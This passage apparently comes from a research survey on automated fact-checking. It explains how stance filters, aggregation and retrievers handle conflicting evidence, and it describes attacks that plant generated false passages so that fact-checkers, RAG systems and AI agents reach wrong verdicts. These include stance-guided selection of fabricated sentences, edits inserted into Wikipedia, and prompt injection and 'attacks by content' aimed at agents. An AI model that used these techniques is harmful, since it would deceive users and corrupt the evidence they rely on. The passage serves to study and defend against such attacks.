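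Kowollik and Aker partly guarded against this by also joining all the candidates into one text and classifying that text. A "refutes" result overrode the rule. On the development set of 19,998 claims, this step added 926 correct "refuted" verdicts and 204 wrong ones.

The points system removed 65% of the irrelevant sentences and 26% of the genuine evidence. Without it, the score for reaching the right verdict with the right evidence fell from 39.3% to 36.7%, while the FEVER baseline scored 31.3%. Selection remained the weak point, since the candidates included the necessary evidence for 77.8% of claims but evidence recall after the cut to five sentences was only 35.8%.

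The system also wrongly gave verdicts on claims that Wikipedia did not contain enough evidence to settle. It labeled 1,710 of these 6,666 claims supported and 1,142 refuted. One overconfident label among nearly 40 candidates can cause such an error.

Kowollik and Aker designed the points to remove stray Wikipedia sentences and tested the system only on FEVER. A sentence earns points for repeating the claim's words, and an adversary could easily write sentences that do this.

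### Combining the labels of all documents

A system can also keep every retrieved document and combine the labels, so that no single passage decides the outcome. FAKTA, an online fact-checker built at MIT, does this separately for different types of source. Nadeem, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *FAKTA*, describe the steps:

1. Search Wikipedia and three lists of news sites, which the website Media Bias/Fact Check has rated for factual accuracy. About 1,300 sites have a high rating, 500 a mixed one and 700 a low one.
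2. Rank the results by how well their titles match the claim, and keep the top documents.
3. Estimate whether each document agrees with the claim, disagrees with it or only discusses it.
4. Average these estimates within each of the four groups of sources.

For a group $G$, the score for stance $k$ is

$$A_k(G) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{d \in G} P(k \mid c, d)$$

A higher average for "agree" counts as evidence that the claim is true, and a higher average for "disagree" as evidence that it is false.

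Suppose eight unreliable sites repeat a false claim and two reliable newspapers deny it. An average over all ten would favour the claim. FAKTA would instead show the user that one group agrees and the other disagrees, which is more informative. But the paper gives no formula for merging the four results, so FAKTA groups documents by source reliability without giving any of them more weight, and the user has to decide which group to believe.

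FAKTA was built to combine search, source ratings, stance detection and explanation in one system, because earlier work had mostly handled them separately. Its evaluation did not test the source ratings, because all of FEVER's evidence comes from Wikipedia. FAKTA, using Google for search, reached the right verdict for 41.2% of FEVER claims when there were three possible verdicts, and for 59.4% when the only options were "supported" and "refuted".

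The three-way result may be weak partly because Nadeem and colleagues used relevance to decide when evidence was missing. Their system returned "not enough information" if the best document's search score fell below a threshold, and the F1 score for this verdict was only 0.28.

Baly and colleagues' simple fact-checker also combined the predicted stances of all documents without separating the sources. In a second test, they replaced each document with a single sentence. For documents that took a side, they used a passage that annotators had marked as showing the stance, and for the rest, they used the sentence most similar to the claim. The classifier's F1 for "agree" rose from 0.60 to 0.74, but the fact-checker's accuracy rose only from 56.2% to 59.7%.

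Better stance labels therefore improved the verdicts only slightly. The classifier was still very poor at recognising disagreement, with an F1 of 0.13, and many of the documents repeated the false claims. Baly and colleagues recommended considering source reliability but left it to future work. Their documents came from an ordinary web search, so the test included existing false reports but none written to fool the system.

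### Having a language model argue each side

An average hides the reasons for a disagreement. Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Opinion Matters*, designed a rule for evidence that contradicts itself, which they consider a major cause of errors in language models. It works in three steps:

1. A language model labels each piece of evidence as supporting or refuting the claim.
2. The same model writes a justification for each side, based on the evidence in that group.
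3. A second model reads the claim and both justifications and gives the verdict. The team trained this model on claims with known verdicts.

In the first step, the model chooses only between "supporting" and "refuting", so it may put background information on one side or the other. The second step has a bigger risk, because if one side has no evidence, the language model writes that side's justification from its own knowledge. The final model then reads two arguments of the same kind, though only one rests on retrieved text.

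The best results came from using Llama to write the justifications and a trained encoder, either RoBERTa or the related XLNet, as the final model. On RAW-FC, a dataset of 2,012 claims with three possible verdicts, macro-F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier system. On LIAR-RAW, which has 12,590 claims and six possible verdicts, macro-F1 was 0.54, compared with 0.42 for the best earlier system.

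The team also varied what RoBERTa read on RAW-FC, which helps to show where the gain came from.

| What RoBERTa read | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.46 |
| Claim and Llama's general account of the evidence | 0.49 |
| Claim and refuting justification | 0.77 |
| Claim and supporting justification | 0.80 |
| Claim and both justifications | 0.88 |

RoBERTa did far better with even one justification than with a general account. XLNet scored higher than RoBERTa with the general account (0.62), but it too did much better with the two justifications (0.87).

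Training the final model was essential. When the team prompted Llama for a verdict without training it, it scored 0.54 with the raw evidence and 0.35 with the two justifications. Perhaps a trained model learns to detect when one of the arguments is forced, whereas an untrained one treats both as plausible. The choice of model to write the justifications also mattered, since RoBERTa scored only 0.49 with those written by Gemma, another open language model.

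Part of the success probably comes from what the language model already knows. On LIAR-RAW claims with no evidence, the system had a macro-F1 of 0.48, higher than its 0.43 on claims with more than 50 pieces of evidence, although the two groups may differ in difficulty. If the model already knows about a claim, that knowledge could protect it against bad evidence, but it also makes the justifications a poor record of what the evidence contains.

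Kumar and colleagues then tested the method in other languages and on claims with images. The evidence in the main experiments came with the datasets, so those results do not show what happens when one of the two groups contains planted passages.

### Ranking results by a known answer

A passage's stance can indicate whether it is true if the system already has the correct answer. The 2020 Health Misinformation Track at TREC, a long-running series of search contests, provided correct answers for 49 topics on health and COVID-19. It used news articles from the first four months of 2020. One task was to rank helpful articles above harmful ones, and another was to find all the articles that spread misinformation.

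Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020*, describe a system that first retrieves 1,000 articles per topic by keyword search. People had rewritten each topic's question as a statement, and a RoBERTa classifier estimates each article's stance on that statement. The system then computes a misinformation score:

$$s(d) = P(\text{stance against the answer} \mid d) - P(\text{stance with the answer} \mid d)$$

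Suppose the statement is that ibuprofen makes COVID-19 worse, and the answer supplied with the topic is "no". If an article agrees with the statement with probability 0.7 and disagrees with probability 0.1, its score is 0.6, and the system moves it down the ranking. If the answer were "yes", the same article would score −0.6 and move up. An article that takes no side scores close to zero.

The final ranking also takes relevance and credibility into account. The credibility classifier uses features such as the page's readability, its web domain and how many other pages link to it, on the assumption that popular pages are reliable. To make the three scores comparable, the system converts each into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the topic's average. One way of combining them is a weighted sum:

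$$S(d) = w_1 z_{\text{relevance}} + w_2 z_{\text{credibility}} - w_3 z_{\text{misinformation}}$$

Under this formula, an article that contradicts the correct answer can still rank high if it is popular and closely matches the topic. To find misinformation, the system reverses the signs of the credibility and misinformation terms.

The design addresses a problem in health search, where a relevant and convincing article can lead someone to a harmful decision. It works only if someone has already settled the question, so it can keep known errors out of the top results but cannot check a new claim.

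Chaves Lima and colleagues also had to use the classifier outside its training domain. No suitable health data existed, so they trained it on the Fake News Challenge, where it reached a macro-F1 of 0.735. Because it could process only 512 tokens at a time, they gave it each article starting from the first sentence that mentioned the topic, such as "ibuprofen". The collection contained real misinformation, but the people who wrote it had no reason to target this classifier.

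### Searching for one side at a time

A filter can only choose among the passages the retriever has found. If all of them support a false claim, the filter cannot add opposing evidence. A system could instead search separately for supporting and opposing passages. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) found in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* that current retrievers are bad at this without special training.

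They studied embedding models, the kind of retriever used in the original RAG system. If $M(Q)$ and $M(D)$ are the lists of numbers for a query and a passage, their similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}(Q, D) = \frac{M(Q) \cdot M(D)}{\lVert M(Q) \rVert \, \lVert M(D) \rVert}$$

The query combined an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", with the claim. For example, if the collection held four arguments against the claim, the team examined the top four results. An argument about the right claim but on the wrong side counted as a stance error, and one about a different claim as off topic.

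Qwen3-Embedding-8B was the strongest of the three models tested. On 71 claims held out from training, its results were almost always on topic, but only 59.7% were correct and 39.7% were stance errors, meaning they argued the wrong side. Because the claims had about as many arguments on each side, this is only slightly better than ignoring the requested stance. The model did better when the query asked for support (63.4% correct) than for opposition (55.9%).

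The team tested which words mattered by removing them from the query one at a time and measuring the change in similarity. Removing "rejecting" should bring the query closer to arguments that support the claim, because the query no longer excludes them. On average, removing a word like this raised the similarity by only about 0.04.

The team then fine-tuned the model on sets of three texts: a query, an argument on the requested side and an argument about the same claim on the other side. Training increased the query's similarity to the first argument and reduced its similarity to the second. Stance errors on the held-out claims fell from 39.7% to 2.0%, and correct results rose to 95.0%. Removing the stance word now raised the query's similarity to wrong-side arguments by 0.24.

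But the model had also become less sensitive to topic. On arguments that GPT-5 had written for another 150 claims, the share of results that took the requested stance but on a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues call this "topical collapse", which they suspect came from the choice of training examples, because the argument marked wrong always concerned the same claim as the right one.

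Many search systems use a reranker, which reorders the retriever's results by reading the query and each passage together, much as a stance classifier does. One standard reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, barely helped the original model, reducing stance errors from 39.7% to 38.5%. Applied to the fine-tuned model's results, it raised stance errors from 2.0% to 35.3%. Reading the two texts together is evidently not enough if the reranker was trained to look for relevance. Developers who fine-tune a retriever for stance could lose most of the benefit by leaving an ordinary reranker in place.

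The team addressed topical collapse in two ways. First, they changed the wrong arguments in the training data. One third still addressed the same claim but took the opposite side, one third took the requested stance but addressed different claims, and one third were wrong in both respects. The number of examples stayed the same.

Second, they replaced half of the same-claim wrong arguments with rewritten versions of correct ones. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, kept the facts in each argument but cut their connection to the claim. For example, an argument for banning cars from a city centre might say that traffic pollutes the air, so a ban would improve health. A rewritten version could accept that traffic pollutes the air but say that a ban would only move it elsewhere. Negating the statement that traffic pollutes the air would have produced a falsehood, which the model being trained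 might have learned to spot instead of the stance. The rewriting raised the average word overlap between opposing arguments from 0.09 to 0.59, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of words.

The team also tried adding a small amount of keyword search, which matches topics well but ignores stance. The table gives results for Qwen3-Embedding-8B on two sets of claims not used in training, TFU (750 claims) and the AVeriTeC set (1,746 claims). Results are percentages of the arguments retrieved. "Off topic" covers arguments that took the requested stance on a different claim.

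| Version | TFU: correct | TFU: stance error | TFU: off topic | AVeriTeC: correct | AVeriTeC: stance error | AVeriTeC: off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.8 | 33.5 | 2.3 | 53.1 | 33.0 | 9.3 |
| First fine-tuning | 82.4 | 3.9 | 11.7 | 65.0 | 3.0 | 29.2 |
| Mixed examples | 83.5 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 65.5 | 3.6 | 28.3 |
| Mixed and rewritten examples | 84.5 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 67.0 | 4.2 | 26.2 |
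| The same, with 10% keyword search | 84.4 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 69.7 | 5.8 | 22.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the first fine-tuning. The remedy added about two points of correct results on each set by removing some off-topic arguments while adding a smaller number of stance errors. This exchange is useful to a fact-checker if a stance classifier labels the results again, because an argument on the wrong side is still useful evidence and an off-topic one is not. If the system instead assumes that every result has the stance it searched for, it will count opposing arguments as support.

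About a quarter of the AVeriTeC results were still off topic after the remedy. This figure may overstate the problem, because the team counted an argument as off topic whenever it belonged to a different claim, and real claims about the same event can share arguments.

On TFU, the full remedy increased the stance errors of the two other models. BGE-Large's error rate rose from 12.4% after the first fine-tuning to 23.2%, and Instructor-XL's rose from 17.5% to 31.4%. Sparacino and colleagues think these models lack the capacity to track topic and stance together.

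Every text in these collections argues for or against some claim, which makes the search easier than on the open web, where most pages on a topic take no side. The experiments also included no arguments written to rank highly for a particular stance.

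## Why a stance filter can let false evidence through

A typical stance filter tests each passage twice. It keeps passage $p$ for claim $c$ only if

$$\mathrm{relevance}(p,c) \ge a \quad \text{and} \quad \max(P_{\text{support}}, P_{\text{oppose}}) \ge b$$

The developer chooses the thresholds $a$ and $b$. The relevance test removes text on other subjects, and the stance test removes text that takes no side. Neither test depends on whether the passage is true, so a false passage can pass both.

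*Where the Truth Lies* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that works much like this. It cuts each web article into snippets of up to four sentences and discards any snippet whose words and word pairs overlap with the claim's by less than 40%. A classifier estimates the probability that each remaining snippet supports the claim and the probability that it refutes it. The system multiplies both probabilities by the overlap and keeps the five snippets with the highest scores. The cutoff is a top five instead of a fixed $b$, but a snippet still gets through by resembling the claim and clearly taking a side.

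A passage written to support a false claim will usually pass the filter without special effort, because it names the claim's subject and agrees with the claim. An attacker can also use a stance classifier to make passing more likely. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes an attack that used a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text generator, to write passages that raise the probability that a classifier assigns to "support".

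Some retrievers also rank generated text higher than human text with the same meaning. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that pair human-written passages with a language model's rewording. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured the rewording in nearly every test. Results for the others were mixed, and on FEVER four of the five general-purpose models favoured the human text. The team traces the preference to the training data, where passages marked relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest, just as generated text tends to be more fluent than human text.

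### Correct labels on false passages, and wrong labels

A stance filter can fail in two ways. In the first, the classifier labels the passage's stance correctly, but the passage is false, as with the made-up sentence saying that Schindler's List won none of the twelve Academy Awards it was nominated for.

The filter can also fail because the classifier assigns the wrong label. A classifier that relies on shared words might label "It is a myth that Schindler's List received no awards" as supporting the claim that the film received no awards. The filter would keep this true sentence, but the system would count it as evidence for the false claim. If the classifier labeled the sentence "neither", the filter would discard it.

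Wrong labels are common even without an attack. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) compared an NLI model's labels for FEVER claims paired with sentences from the correct Wikipedia page and with sentences from other pages, most of them irrelevant. The model predicted far more contradictions on the irrelevant pages, apparently because it failed to detect that a sentence was about something else. For instance, it could label a sentence saying that another film won two awards as contradicting the claim that Schindler's List won seven. The relevance test therefore has to remove such sentences before the stance test runs.

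A better stance classifier mislabels fewer passages, but it does not keep out false ones. This is easy to overlook because fact-checking research, as Hardalov and colleagues describe it, treats the stance of the evidence as a label for whether the claim is true.

Wording alone is also a poor guide to whether a generated passage is true. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, found that people write differently when they try to deceive, whereas language models keep the same style whatever the purpose. A detector based on style could therefore identify machine-written text but not determine whether it was false.

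### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claim is false and the retriever finds eight passages. Five are genuine, of which two oppose the claim, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.70, and three are neutral. An attacker planted the other three, which support the claim with a probability of 0.95 each.

The classifier labels all eight passages correctly. With $b = 0.6$, the filter discards the three neutral passages and keeps the other five, so the planted share rises from three of eight to three of five. If the verifier adds up the probabilities on each side, support totals 2.85 and opposition 1.60, so the verdict is "supported", whereas it would have been "refuted" without the planted passages.

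In this case, the verdict would have flipped even without the filter, because the neutral passages it removes add nothing to either total. Removing them also leaves the ratio of planted to opposing passages at three to two.

The filter does matter if the verdict depends on what share of the passages agree. Suppose the verifier gives a verdict only when more than half of the passages it reads support the claim or more than half refute it, and otherwise answers "not enough information". The table shows the outcome as the attacker plants more passages.

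| Planted passages | Verdict without filter | Verdict with filter | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not enough information | Refuted | Helps |
| 1 | Not enough information | Refuted | Helps |
| 2 | Not enough information | Not enough information | None |
| 3 to 5 | Not enough information | Supported | Hurts |
| 6 or more | Supported | Supported | None |

Neutral passages dilute the evidence on both sides. Removing them lets the system reach the right answer when genuine evidence outnumbers planted evidence, but it turns a harmless abstention into a wrong verdict when planted evidence outnumbers genuine evidence.

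Raising the threshold $b$ does not necessarily make the filter safer. Suppose the verifier adds up probabilities, as before, but there is only one planted passage. With $b = 0.6$, opposition wins by 1.60 to 0.95. With $b = 0.75$, the filter discards the weaker opposing passage, and support wins by 0.95 to 0.90. With $b = 0.92$, only the planted passage is left, and above 0.95 the filter discards every passage.

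This happens because the planted passage takes a clearer side than the genuine ones, which is probably common. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected evidence from the web for 1,329 claims and had people label its stance. Of the 5,399 relevant pieces, 33% refuted the claim, 17% supported it and 51% were insufficient to settle it. Nearly half of the insufficient pieces leaned towards one side. About a sixth of the collection consists of summaries from fact-checking articles, so an ordinary search would probably return evidence that is even less clear. They also note that generated evidence often addresses the claim more directly than real search results do.

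The system could also give some sources less weight. If each planted passage counts for $w$ times as much as a genuine one, then $m$ of them win when

$$0.95\,m\,w > 1.60$$

At equal weight, two planted passages are enough for the attack to succeed. At half weight the attacker needs four, and at a tenth of the weight, 17. Weighting therefore increases the number of passages the attacker needs, but it doesn't stop the attack unless the system also limits how much a group of sources can contribute in total.

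Popat and colleagues score a website by the share of its articles that supported true claims or refuted false ones, and use the score to weight its articles in the verdict. For a new site with no articles on previously checked claims, this formula gives zero divided by zero, so the developer has to choose a default score.

Language models that read all the passages in one prompt do not explicitly sum the evidence, but they can also be swayed more by how many passages support a claim than by where those passages come from. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. Most models preferred a government agency or newspaper to an individual. But when two social media accounts each supplied the same table of facts, all 13 sided with them against a government source. Showing the table twice under one account's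 name had nearly the same effect, whereas showing it once under both names left the preference for the government source intact. The models apparently responded to the repeated text, not to the number of independent sources. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

Because these facts were fictional, the models could not check them against what they had learned in training.

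### What the filter keeps out

Retrievers can return passages that share a claim's topic but don't support it, and a stance filter can help remove them. *Improve Dense Passage Retrieval with Entailment Tuning* (2024) tested retrievers on passages that entail a statement, passages that share its topic without supporting it, and random text. The retrievers separated out the random text well but struggled to tell the other two apart. A sentence such as "We discuss later whether Schindler's List received no awards" repeats the whole claim but provides no evidence. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) uses this kind of sentence to explain why it selects evidence by entailment and contradiction scores instead of similarity.

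In the tests by Yoran and colleagues, a related filter undid the damage from random passages.

The filter also limits what an attacker can plant. Some attacks on retrievers change a passage word by word until it ranks highly, often producing gibberish. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* that such a passage is useless against a fact-checker if the verifier ignores it. The attacker needs text that ranks well and pushes the verifier towards a particular wrong verdict. A stance filter should make this harder, because it is unlikely to give gibberish a high probability of supporting or opposing a claim, although classifiers that rely on shared words might sometimes do so.

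The passages that Qazi and colleagues generated show what an attacker would have to write instead. One claim, labelled true in their data, is that Amazon asked the public for donations to fund sick leave for contractors and seasonal workers during the pandemic. Their language model wrote five sentences against it, each using a different tactic:

- Official statements confirm that Amazon did not seek such donations.
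- A labour organisation reports that Amazon mostly used its existing benefit programmes.
- Employees gained access to healthcare mainly because Amazon expanded its insurance plans.
- Any sick leave contributions went only to full-time corporate staff.
- Internal audits found no record of a donation campaign.

A strict stance filter would probably keep the first and last sentences, which directly contradict the claim. It might well discard the sentence about insurance, which does not state whether Amazon asked for donations. The filter would therefore block some of the attacker's subtler evidence but let the most direct denials through.

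A filter that forces attackers to write coherent, one-sided text stops careless attacks and accidental noise, but language models can now write such text easily. The team used Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to produce more than 58,000 such sentences, applying the same five tactics to every claim of a given type.

The verifier may also accept false evidence that the filter lets through. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave language models pairs of real web paragraphs that disagreed on a contentious question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and counted how often the models gave each paragraph's answer. The models chose a paragraph's answer substantially more often when it included an added line saying that the text was about the question, while changes such as adding scientific references had little effect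 or a negative one. The models dated from 2023 and were told to use only the paragraphs provided. If newer models behave similarly, the verifier, much like the relevance test, favors text that looks relevant to the question.

### Attacks by content

The same problem affects AI agents, which search the web and act for a user. Much security research on agents concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, such as to ignore the user and send money to a certain account. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that the attacker doesn't need an instruction and can simply put false claims on the page.

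In one of Schlichtkrull's examples, a website sells airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for the cheapest ticket might buy one because the offer seems to serve its user. If the refund is a lie, the attacker gets the money without giving the agent any command. Schlichtkrull calls this an attack by content, and the term also covers pages that mislead through bias or omission. Defences that look for hidden commands do not help, because these pages contain none.

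Evidence planted to mislead a fact-checker fits this definition. A later paper, *Lazy Grounding* (2026), shows that the text need not be false. It misleads search agents with correct evidence about a slightly different question. The agents apply this evidence to the original question without checking that the details match.

Schlichtkrull's remedy is to have agents fact-check what they read, in five steps:

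1. Choose which claims are worth checking, since checking everything would be slow and expensive.
2. Search for other evidence about those claims.
3. Assess how reliable the sources are.
4. Decide whether to believe each claim, including what to do if the evidence is missing or contradictory.
5. Explain the decision to the user.

To test the idea, he wrote 60 scenarios with the help of a language model, covering finance, healthcare, law, politics, charity and useless products. In each, an agent had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. He then repeated the test with a sentence refuting the document, with a critical note about its source, and with both. The table shows the percentage of documents that five of the 19 models passed on.

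| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 43.3 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| Command R+ | 98.3 | 76.7 | 38.3 | 31.7 |

Without help, the 19 models passed along an average of 88.6% of the documents. The rate was highest for fake charities, at 99.5%. Larger models did not consistently perform better, and all 19 models date from 2025 or earlier.

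The experiment shows that models can use a good refutation when given one. Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and source warnings himself, so the experiment did not test the hardest steps, including whether models can find a refutation on their own. The metric also counts only misleading documents, so a model that rejected every document would score perfectly.

Schlichtkrull acknowledges that fact-checking does not guarantee protection. He says the best systems at the time were 60–65% accurate on real-world claims, and notes that attackers could also plant false text in the sources a fact-checker searches. If that fact-checker selects evidence by relevance and stance, the planted text can pass as before. He suggests consulting databases of published fact-checks, a promising defence because misleading claims often recur. These databases offer much less protection against a new claim, such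 as an appeal from a fake charity just after a disaster, when the agent may need to decide before anyone has investigated.

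## First tests with fabricated evidence, 2022 and 2023

Two early studies measured the effect of adding generated text to a fact-checker's evidence corpus. Both mainly attacked systems built for FEVER, in which a retriever picks five sentences and a verifier processes them together. These systems had no stance filter, but their verifiers perform much the same task as a stance classifier. The later study also used a stance classifier to choose the planted text, so its attack is closer to the one a stance filter would have to withstand.

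### Articles generated from the claims

Du and colleagues used Grover, a billion-parameter language model trained to write news, to generate ten false articles for each claim, with the claim as the title. They split the articles into paragraphs and added nearly a million of these to FEVER's 5.4 million Wikipedia entries. They used only claims labelled refuted or "not enough information", so an article that agreed with its title always supported a wrong verdict.

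One claim was that Starrcade, a professional wrestling event, was annual and began in 1988. Wikipedia lists the 1988 event as the sixth, which refutes the claim. An article generated by Grover described a monthly event that ran from 1988 to 2003. This contradicted "annual" but repeated the false start date.

The team attacked three systems that ranked high on FEVER's public leaderboard. KGAT connects the five sentences in a graph and reasons over it, CorefBERT is a version of KGAT that better tracks which words refer to the same thing, and MLA uses a different verifier and a more carefully trained retriever. All three normally find pages through Wikipedia's own search, which returns only existing pages, so Du and colleagues made a planted paragraph available whenever it mentioned the same Wikipedia subjects as the claim. The experiment assumes that planted text reaches the system and tests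 whether the system then selects it and treats it as true.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Evidence available | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 73.05 | 70.76 | 75.92 |
| Wikipedia, with one planted sentence retrieved | 34.80 | 34.08 | 60.93 |
| Wikipedia and all planted articles | 28.59 | 29.02 | 51.86 |
| Planted articles only | 21.18 | 23.43 | 29.05 |

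For CorefBERT, a single planted sentence did most of the damage. The changed verdicts mostly became "supported", as intended.

Planted sentences can displace genuine evidence, so some of the loss in accuracy might come from missing evidence. To check this, the team replaced the planted sentences with random ones from Wikipedia. KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims then fell by 6.63 points, compared with 30.05 for the planted sentences. On "not enough information" claims, the losses were 7.73 and 53.42 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the content of the planted sentences.

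Claims without enough evidence were easier to attack than refuted ones. CorefBERT's accuracy fell from 72.07% to 17.54% on the first group and from 74.03% to 39.63% on the second, although the share of planted sentences was about the same. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of competing information. A stance filter would probably not help here, because only the planted sentences support or refute the claim.

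Giving KGAT more evidence did not help either. With ten sentences instead of five, one of them planted, it lost 23.69 points on refuted claims instead of 23.87, and slightly more on the other claims. KGAT behaved like the verifier in the earlier worked example that added up the evidence on each side. Neutral passages did not protect that verifier, though they did protect the one that needed a majority.

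MLA held up much better, especially on refuted claims, where its accuracy fell only from 78.71% to 71.84%. Its retriever had trained on harder examples, in which a sentence fits the topic but has no bearing on the claim. Du and colleagues swapped the retrievers of MLA and KGAT to find out how much this mattered:

| Retriever | Verifier | Refuted claims correct | "Not enough information" claims correct |
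|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT | KGAT | 42.45% | 15.59% |
| MLA | KGAT | 49.89% | 18.18% |
| MLA | MLA | 71.84% | 31.87% |
| KGAT | MLA | 23.42% | 30.24% |

Planted text made up 62.5% of the sentences that KGAT's retriever selected and 50.1% of those that MLA's selected. That 12-point difference seems too small to explain why MLA's verifier lost 48 points on refuted claims after the swap. Du and colleagues suspect that each verifier had adapted to the sentences its own retriever usually supplies. If so, replacing one component could make a system less robust than earlier tests had shown.

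### Copied claims, real news and human readers

Grover sometimes copied the claim word for word, which a real campaign might not do. Du and colleagues found this in about 20% of claims and report that the systems got these claims wrong more often. They say the copying does not change their conclusions, and a rough calculation supports this for CorefBERT. Even if CorefBERT got all of those claims wrong, its accuracy on the other 80% would be only about 36% (28.59 divided by 0.8), half its normal level. The same calculation gives MLA about 65%, compared with 75.92% without the attack, so copying could explain more than half of MLA's loss in accuracy.

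The team also compared Grover's articles with real news. They used the claims' keywords to collect 74 million documents from online news published since 2018, and gave these to the systems in place of the generated articles. The search found at least one news document for 99% of claims, but the retriever selected sentences from the news for only 17%. With the generated articles, the search found at least one for 87% of claims, and the retriever selected sentences from them for 65%. The news lowered KGAT's accuracy from 70.76% to 67.10%, while the generated articles lowered it to 29.02%.

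Du and colleagues conclude that generated disinformation misleads these systems more than false content written by people. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because the news articles they used only shared keywords with the claims and most were probably not false. As the team partly acknowledges, few journalists have reason to dispute details such as when a wrestling event began. The result does show that generated text can target a claim precisely. A language model can write about subjects that nobody else has covered, where fact-checkers have the least genuine evidence.

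People had trouble recognising the planted text. For 1,000 claims, three online workers looked at five retrieved passages and marked those they thought a machine had written. They found only 23.6% of the generated passages, and fewer than half of the passages they marked were generated. The workers had no special training and were asked to identify machine-written text, not false statements. Looking up a fact, such as the date of the first Starrcade, would have been much easier.

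### Scientific and medical claims

On SciFact, the team added almost 22,000 generated documents to about 5,200 genuine abstracts. Here the systems searched the whole collection themselves, so the experiment did not need the assumption about retrieval. The scores for finding abstracts and labelling them correctly fell for all three systems tested:

| System | Genuine abstracts only | With planted documents |
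|---|---|---|
| VeriSci | 51.03 | 25.57 |
| SciKGAT | 58.04 | 37.46 |
| ParagraphJoint | 55.52 | 41.31 |

Since these scores also depend on finding the right abstracts, part of the fall probably came from planted text crowding them out.

Grover was trained on little scientific writing, and some of its output was barely coherent. One passage on diabetes in India included a survey figure of "-9 145 trillion". The attack still worked, so the planted documents did not need to look like real abstracts.

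COVID-Fact contains claims from a Reddit forum about COVID-19, along with false versions made by changing key words. Its baseline system finds evidence through Google. On 271 refuted claims, planted articles lowered the system's accuracy from 83.8% to 69.4%, a smaller drop than KGAT or CorefBERT had on FEVER.

### Single sentences in genuine articles

Du and colleagues also added sentences to existing Wikipedia articles, as a dishonest editor might. For the false claim that Damon Albarn's debut album came out in 2011, they added "Albarn's first album was released in 2011." These paraphrases lowered CorefBERT's accuracy from 73.05% to 32.62%, nearly as much as adding whole articles did.

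For comparison, the team changed names and numbers so that the sentence no longer supported the claim, as in "Matt Coldplay's debut album was released in 202." A verifier should ignore such a sentence. KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims barely changed, but on "not enough information" claims it fell from 69.01% to 16.74%, lower than with the paraphrases. The altered sentences therefore work because KGAT mistakes them for support, whereas it is right to treat the paraphrases as support.

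Inserting the claim itself had the largest effect, reducing CorefBERT's accuracy to 4.78%, because the model treated mere repetition of the claim as evidence for it.

### An attacker who can only add text

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, set out more systematically what an attacker might want and be able to do. Their threat model has four parts:

- **Target.** The attacker either plants supporting evidence for a false claim or camouflages genuine evidence so that the system no longer finds or uses it.
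- **Constraints.** The attacker may be able to replace existing text or only add to it, and may need to preserve much of the original wording to avoid notice.
- **Capabilities.** An attack may require a retriever, a stance classifier, a text generator or some combination of these.
- **Knowledge.** The attacker may know a lot or a little about the defender's retriever, verifier and training data.

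In the main planting experiments, the attacker could only add text, usually two sentences per claim. Allowing only additions is realistic for the web, where few people can alter a newspaper's archive. The attacker had a copy of the defender's retriever but no access to the verifier.

Abdelnabi and Fritz tested two ways of fabricating evidence. One removes the words in a genuine evidence sentence that matter most to the claim, then has a language model fill the gaps so that the sentence agrees with the claim. For the false claim that Telemundo is an English-language network, the system changed Wikipedia's "American Spanish language" to "English language" and kept most of the details about who owns the network. The result looks like an ordinary encyclopedia sentence because most of its wording comes from Wikipedia.

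The other method generates new sentences with GPT-2, which the team fine-tuned on true claims and the evidence for them. For the claim that the actor Tilda Swinton is a vegan, one generated sentence praised her "work as a vegan and as a journalist". This method works even when Wikipedia has no relevant sentence to rewrite.

### Stance-guided selection

Text generators of this period often failed to take the side the attacker wanted. Given the false claim that the actor Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, GPT-2 produced a sentence saying that she became a teacher and writer, which refutes the claim. Abdelnabi and Fritz addressed this by generating many candidates and using a stance classifier to pick the ones that most clearly supported the claim. They call this "stance filtering", although it is the attacker who does it. For a claim $c$ and a set of candidates $G$, the attacker picks

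$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in G} P_A(\text{support} \mid c, p)$$

where $P_A$ is the probability from the attacker's own classifier.

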